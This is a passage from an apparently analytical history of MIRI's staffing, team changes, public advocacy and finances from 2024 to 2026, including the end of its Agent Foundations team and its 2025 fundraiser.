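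It is unclear whether anyone succeeded her. On the team's page, MIRI calls her the "former research lead" and lists three researchers but no new lead. The May 2026 staff page lists four technical governance researchers and no research manager. Even counting a data scientist who may belong to it, the team had barely reached the lower end of its target for 2024.

Aaron Scher, who joined in July 2024, has become the team's most visible member. He spoke about verification to the Scientific Advisory Board of the UN Secretary-General in 2025 and wrote a policy statement for MIRI in 2026, but this doesn't show that he manages the others. The team seems to have coped without a named lead, since a workshop at a major machine learning conference accepted six of the team's papers in 2026. The team also planned a research fellowship that year for 5 to 20 people, according to *Technical AI Governance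 research at MIRI*.

### Parting with Agent Foundations

While Thiergart was building the governance team, MIRI was closing an older team, Agent Foundations, which studied the theory of idealised reasoners. Abram Demski, one of its members, studied the conditions under which an AI that can modify itself would keep the properties that make it safe. MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently.

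Soares and Yudkowsky had set the team up and sponsored it within MIRI. As AI advanced, they came to doubt that this kind of work could produce significant results in time. The leadership considered changing the team's focus or offering it fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives and administers money for a group that otherwise runs itself. MIRI already had such an arrangement with the research group AI Impacts, but decided against one for this team.

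A commenter on the newsletter found this surprising. The point of a pause is to use the extra time, so the commenter asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor research on problems that somebody would have to solve. This is a good objection to the reason MIRI gave, because if the research was too slow, the halt MIRI was now trying to bring about would give it more time.

A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations. This reason is more convincing than the argument about time, although the employee did not say what was wrong with the approach. It also does not explain why MIRI rejected fiscal sponsorship, which would have let donors with more hope pay for the work.

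Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the split, then changed their mind after talking to the team. Outside MIRI, the researchers could raise their own money and choose their own agendas, and would no longer depend on an organisation that had lost faith in their work. Someone else said that funders who disliked MIRI's politics might now support the research. But at the time, the team had not yet agreed on a leader or a common agenda.

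The process was hard on the researchers. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that dealing with the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had been out of a job for over a month, had not yet found funding, and was asking for monthly donations online. He was also tired of secret research, which he thought had slowed the work by cutting it off from outside feedback.

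In late 2025, Duncan Sabien, who worked for MIRI, still counted the team among MIRI's successes. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, he called it a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI.

### Communications under Duleba and after

Gretta Duleba's team started 2024 with two people, herself and Rob Bensinger, who had largely done the work alone since 2014. She hired Harlan Stewart in February and the writers Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe in late April. Her *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) had one objective, to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. She divided the work into "rocks", which were lasting pieces such as books, websites and explainers, and "waves", which were responses to the news such as interviews and posts.

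The rocks took much longer than planned. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes trouble with web developers, changes of strategy and many false starts on the text of a new website, which missed its 2024 launch dates. By spring Duleba had concluded that disagreement about the audience was a major obstacle. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people misread MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience explaining hard ideas to ordinary people. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work.

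A retreat in August settled some of these differences. For others, Rogero tried services that test messages quickly, and Duleba held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI.

In December 2024 a reader asked whether two governance papers and four media appearances by Yudkowsky were MIRI's full output for the year. A member of the communications team replied that there was more, but conceded that the public output had been "quite small" because MIRI was still building up its teams. That is a fair excuse for a first year, but the supporter who had worried about skills was partly right, since even a team hired for communications needed most of that year to learn how to explain MIRI's views to the public.

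Duleba managed the team for about a year and a half by her own count. In late 2024 she stepped back to help Yudkowsky write, edit and launch *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, and Sabien took over some of her duties. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. After the launch Duleba had too little to do and wanted to return to technical work. She began full-time alignment research on 1 January 2026 and left MIRI on good terms around the same time.

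MIRI then expanded the team quickly. In December 2025 it had roughly seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky. That month MIRI (2025) advertised for two to eight more, with most salaries between $80,000 and $160,000, and named Sabien as the contact. MIRI reported that by March 2026 the team had grown "from 5 people to 13". The starting figure of five is probably lower because it leaves out Soares and Yudkowsky. If so, MIRI added eight people in about three months, the most it had advertised for.

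In May 2026 the staff page listed ten people with communications or media titles. The other three may have had different titles, worked as contractors or left. Nobody had Duleba's old title. Donald Gauvreau was core communications manager, a job MIRI had advertised as handling the website, blog, inboxes and existing social media. Stewart was head of outreach. They appear to have divided her work, but it is unclear who, if anyone, led the whole team. Sabien was not on the page.

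The larger team now produces far more. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a news service with daily commentary and a daily podcast. The service also covers jobs, privacy and robots, because MIRI hopes readers who come for these subjects will become more interested in the long-term danger.

### Bourgon as a public advocate

Bourgon had mostly written for MIRI's supporters as chief operating officer, but as chief executive he also had to persuade people who didn't already support it. He was one of sixteen people at the Senate forum, and Stewart called his statement there the best current write-up of MIRI's policy recommendations. In October 2023 Bourgon had doubted that MIRI should make talking directly to policymakers an important focus, but by December 2025 he, Soares and the governance researchers were doing most of its work with policymakers and national security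 officials.

In late November 2025 a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited Bourgon to testify. He sits on the executive committee of a project on AI and nuclear command systems at the Institute for Security and Technology, which Thiergart joined after leaving MIRI. In spring 2026 he was due to debate the policy analyst Dean Ball at Yale on whether governments should ban superintelligence, but a travel delay kept Ball away and the organisers turned the event into a conversation with Bourgon. He also appeared on Fox News, where he linked Anthropic's Mythos model to wider worries about advanced AI.

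Soares and Yudkowsky remain MIRI's two best-known figures. They gave most of the interviews about their book, and in early 2026 they helped brief Senator Bernie Sanders on the dangers of superintelligence. But Bourgon may have an advantage with some audiences. One listener praised him for sounding grounded and reasonable on a *Politico* podcast, and hoped he could nudge Yudkowsky towards the same style. A critic of the 2025 fundraiser argued that MIRI's leading figures took criticism too badly to be effective advocates, but later admitted to misremembering important details of past exchanges with them.

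The effect of this work is hard to judge. MIRI found its conversations with policymakers more productive in late 2025 than a year earlier, and several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI acknowledged it did not yet know how much of this would lead to action.

### Paying for the new teams

MIRI had planned to hold a fundraiser in 2024, its first in five years, but found that it could wait because MIRI had spent less than expected and its investments in stocks and bonds had done well. In December Alex Vermeer, the chief operating officer, wrote that MIRI would spend about $5.6 million that year and finish it with $16 million in reserve. He was less sure about the future, because he did not know whether donors who had supported alignment research would also pay for communications and policy.

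Spending rose to about $7.1 million in 2025, slightly above the $6.5 million to $7 million he had forecast. MIRI expected to end the year with $10 million if it raised nothing more. Reserves fell by less than MIRI spent, so donations and investment returns must have brought in about $1 million. Producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned.

For 2026, MIRI's median projection was $8 million, with a possible high of more than $10 million. It divided the median as follows:

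| Category | People | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | $1.3M | $1.2M | $2.6M |
| Outreach | $2.0M | $1.2M | $3.2M |
| Research | $2.1M | $0.2M | $2.3M |

The figures are rounded, so they do not add up exactly. Operations accounted for almost a third of the budget, slightly more than research, which included most of the governance team's work. The staff page lists only two operations employees, Brittany Ferrero and Martin Lucas, besides Vermeer and the chief financial officer, Jimmy Rintjema, so the $1.3 million for people probably also covers others, perhaps including Bourgon. MIRI calls the "other costs" of operations the cost of doing business.

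MIRI tries to keep two years of spending in reserve, or $16 million at $8 million a year. It expected to have $10 million, so Vermeer wrote an appeal for the other $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, offered to match the first $1.6 million donated by 31 December.

Some readers wanted more information before they gave. One asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years, and for evidence that past projects had met their goals. Sabien replied that MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without exhaustively justifying each one, and that donors who preferred a more predictable product should give less. He described a "core administrative apparatus that needs to be continually funded" and money that MIRI could move fairly freely between projects. The critic answered that other charities with equally varied work still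 had to explain their results. The critic seems right, especially since MIRI was asking the public for several million dollars.

By Christmas Eve, donors had given $514,853, leaving more than $1 million of the matching grant unclaimed with a week left. They gave another $1,287,584 from Christmas Day onwards, including $582,427 on the last day of the year. With the full match, the appeal raised $3.4 million, about 57% of its goal, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 350 people gave. More than half were new donors, and they provided 38% of the donated money, which partly answered Vermeer's worry.

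MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest of its fundraising goal. In January, however, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete it, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled. Adding the appeal and both gifts to the expected $10 million in reserves gives about $26 million, or more than three years of spending at the median budget. The two donors supplied nearly four fifths of the new money, so MIRI still depended heavily on a few large gifts, as it had in 2021.

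### The leadership in 2026

In May 2026 Bourgon was still chief executive, Soares president, Vermeer chief operating officer and Rintjema chief financial officer. Soares and Yudkowsky remained on the board with Blake Borgeson, Anna Salamon and Edwin Evans. All five insiders whom MIRI appointed or promoted in 2023 were still in its leadership. Thiergart and Duleba, the two senior hires from outside, had left, and MIRI had not publicly filled either post under its old title.

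There is no sign of a change in leadership since then. In the second half of 2026, MIRI published Scher's policy statement, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed "on behalf of MIRI". Vermeer and Rintjema did not sign, but the statement was about policy, so they may still have held their posts.
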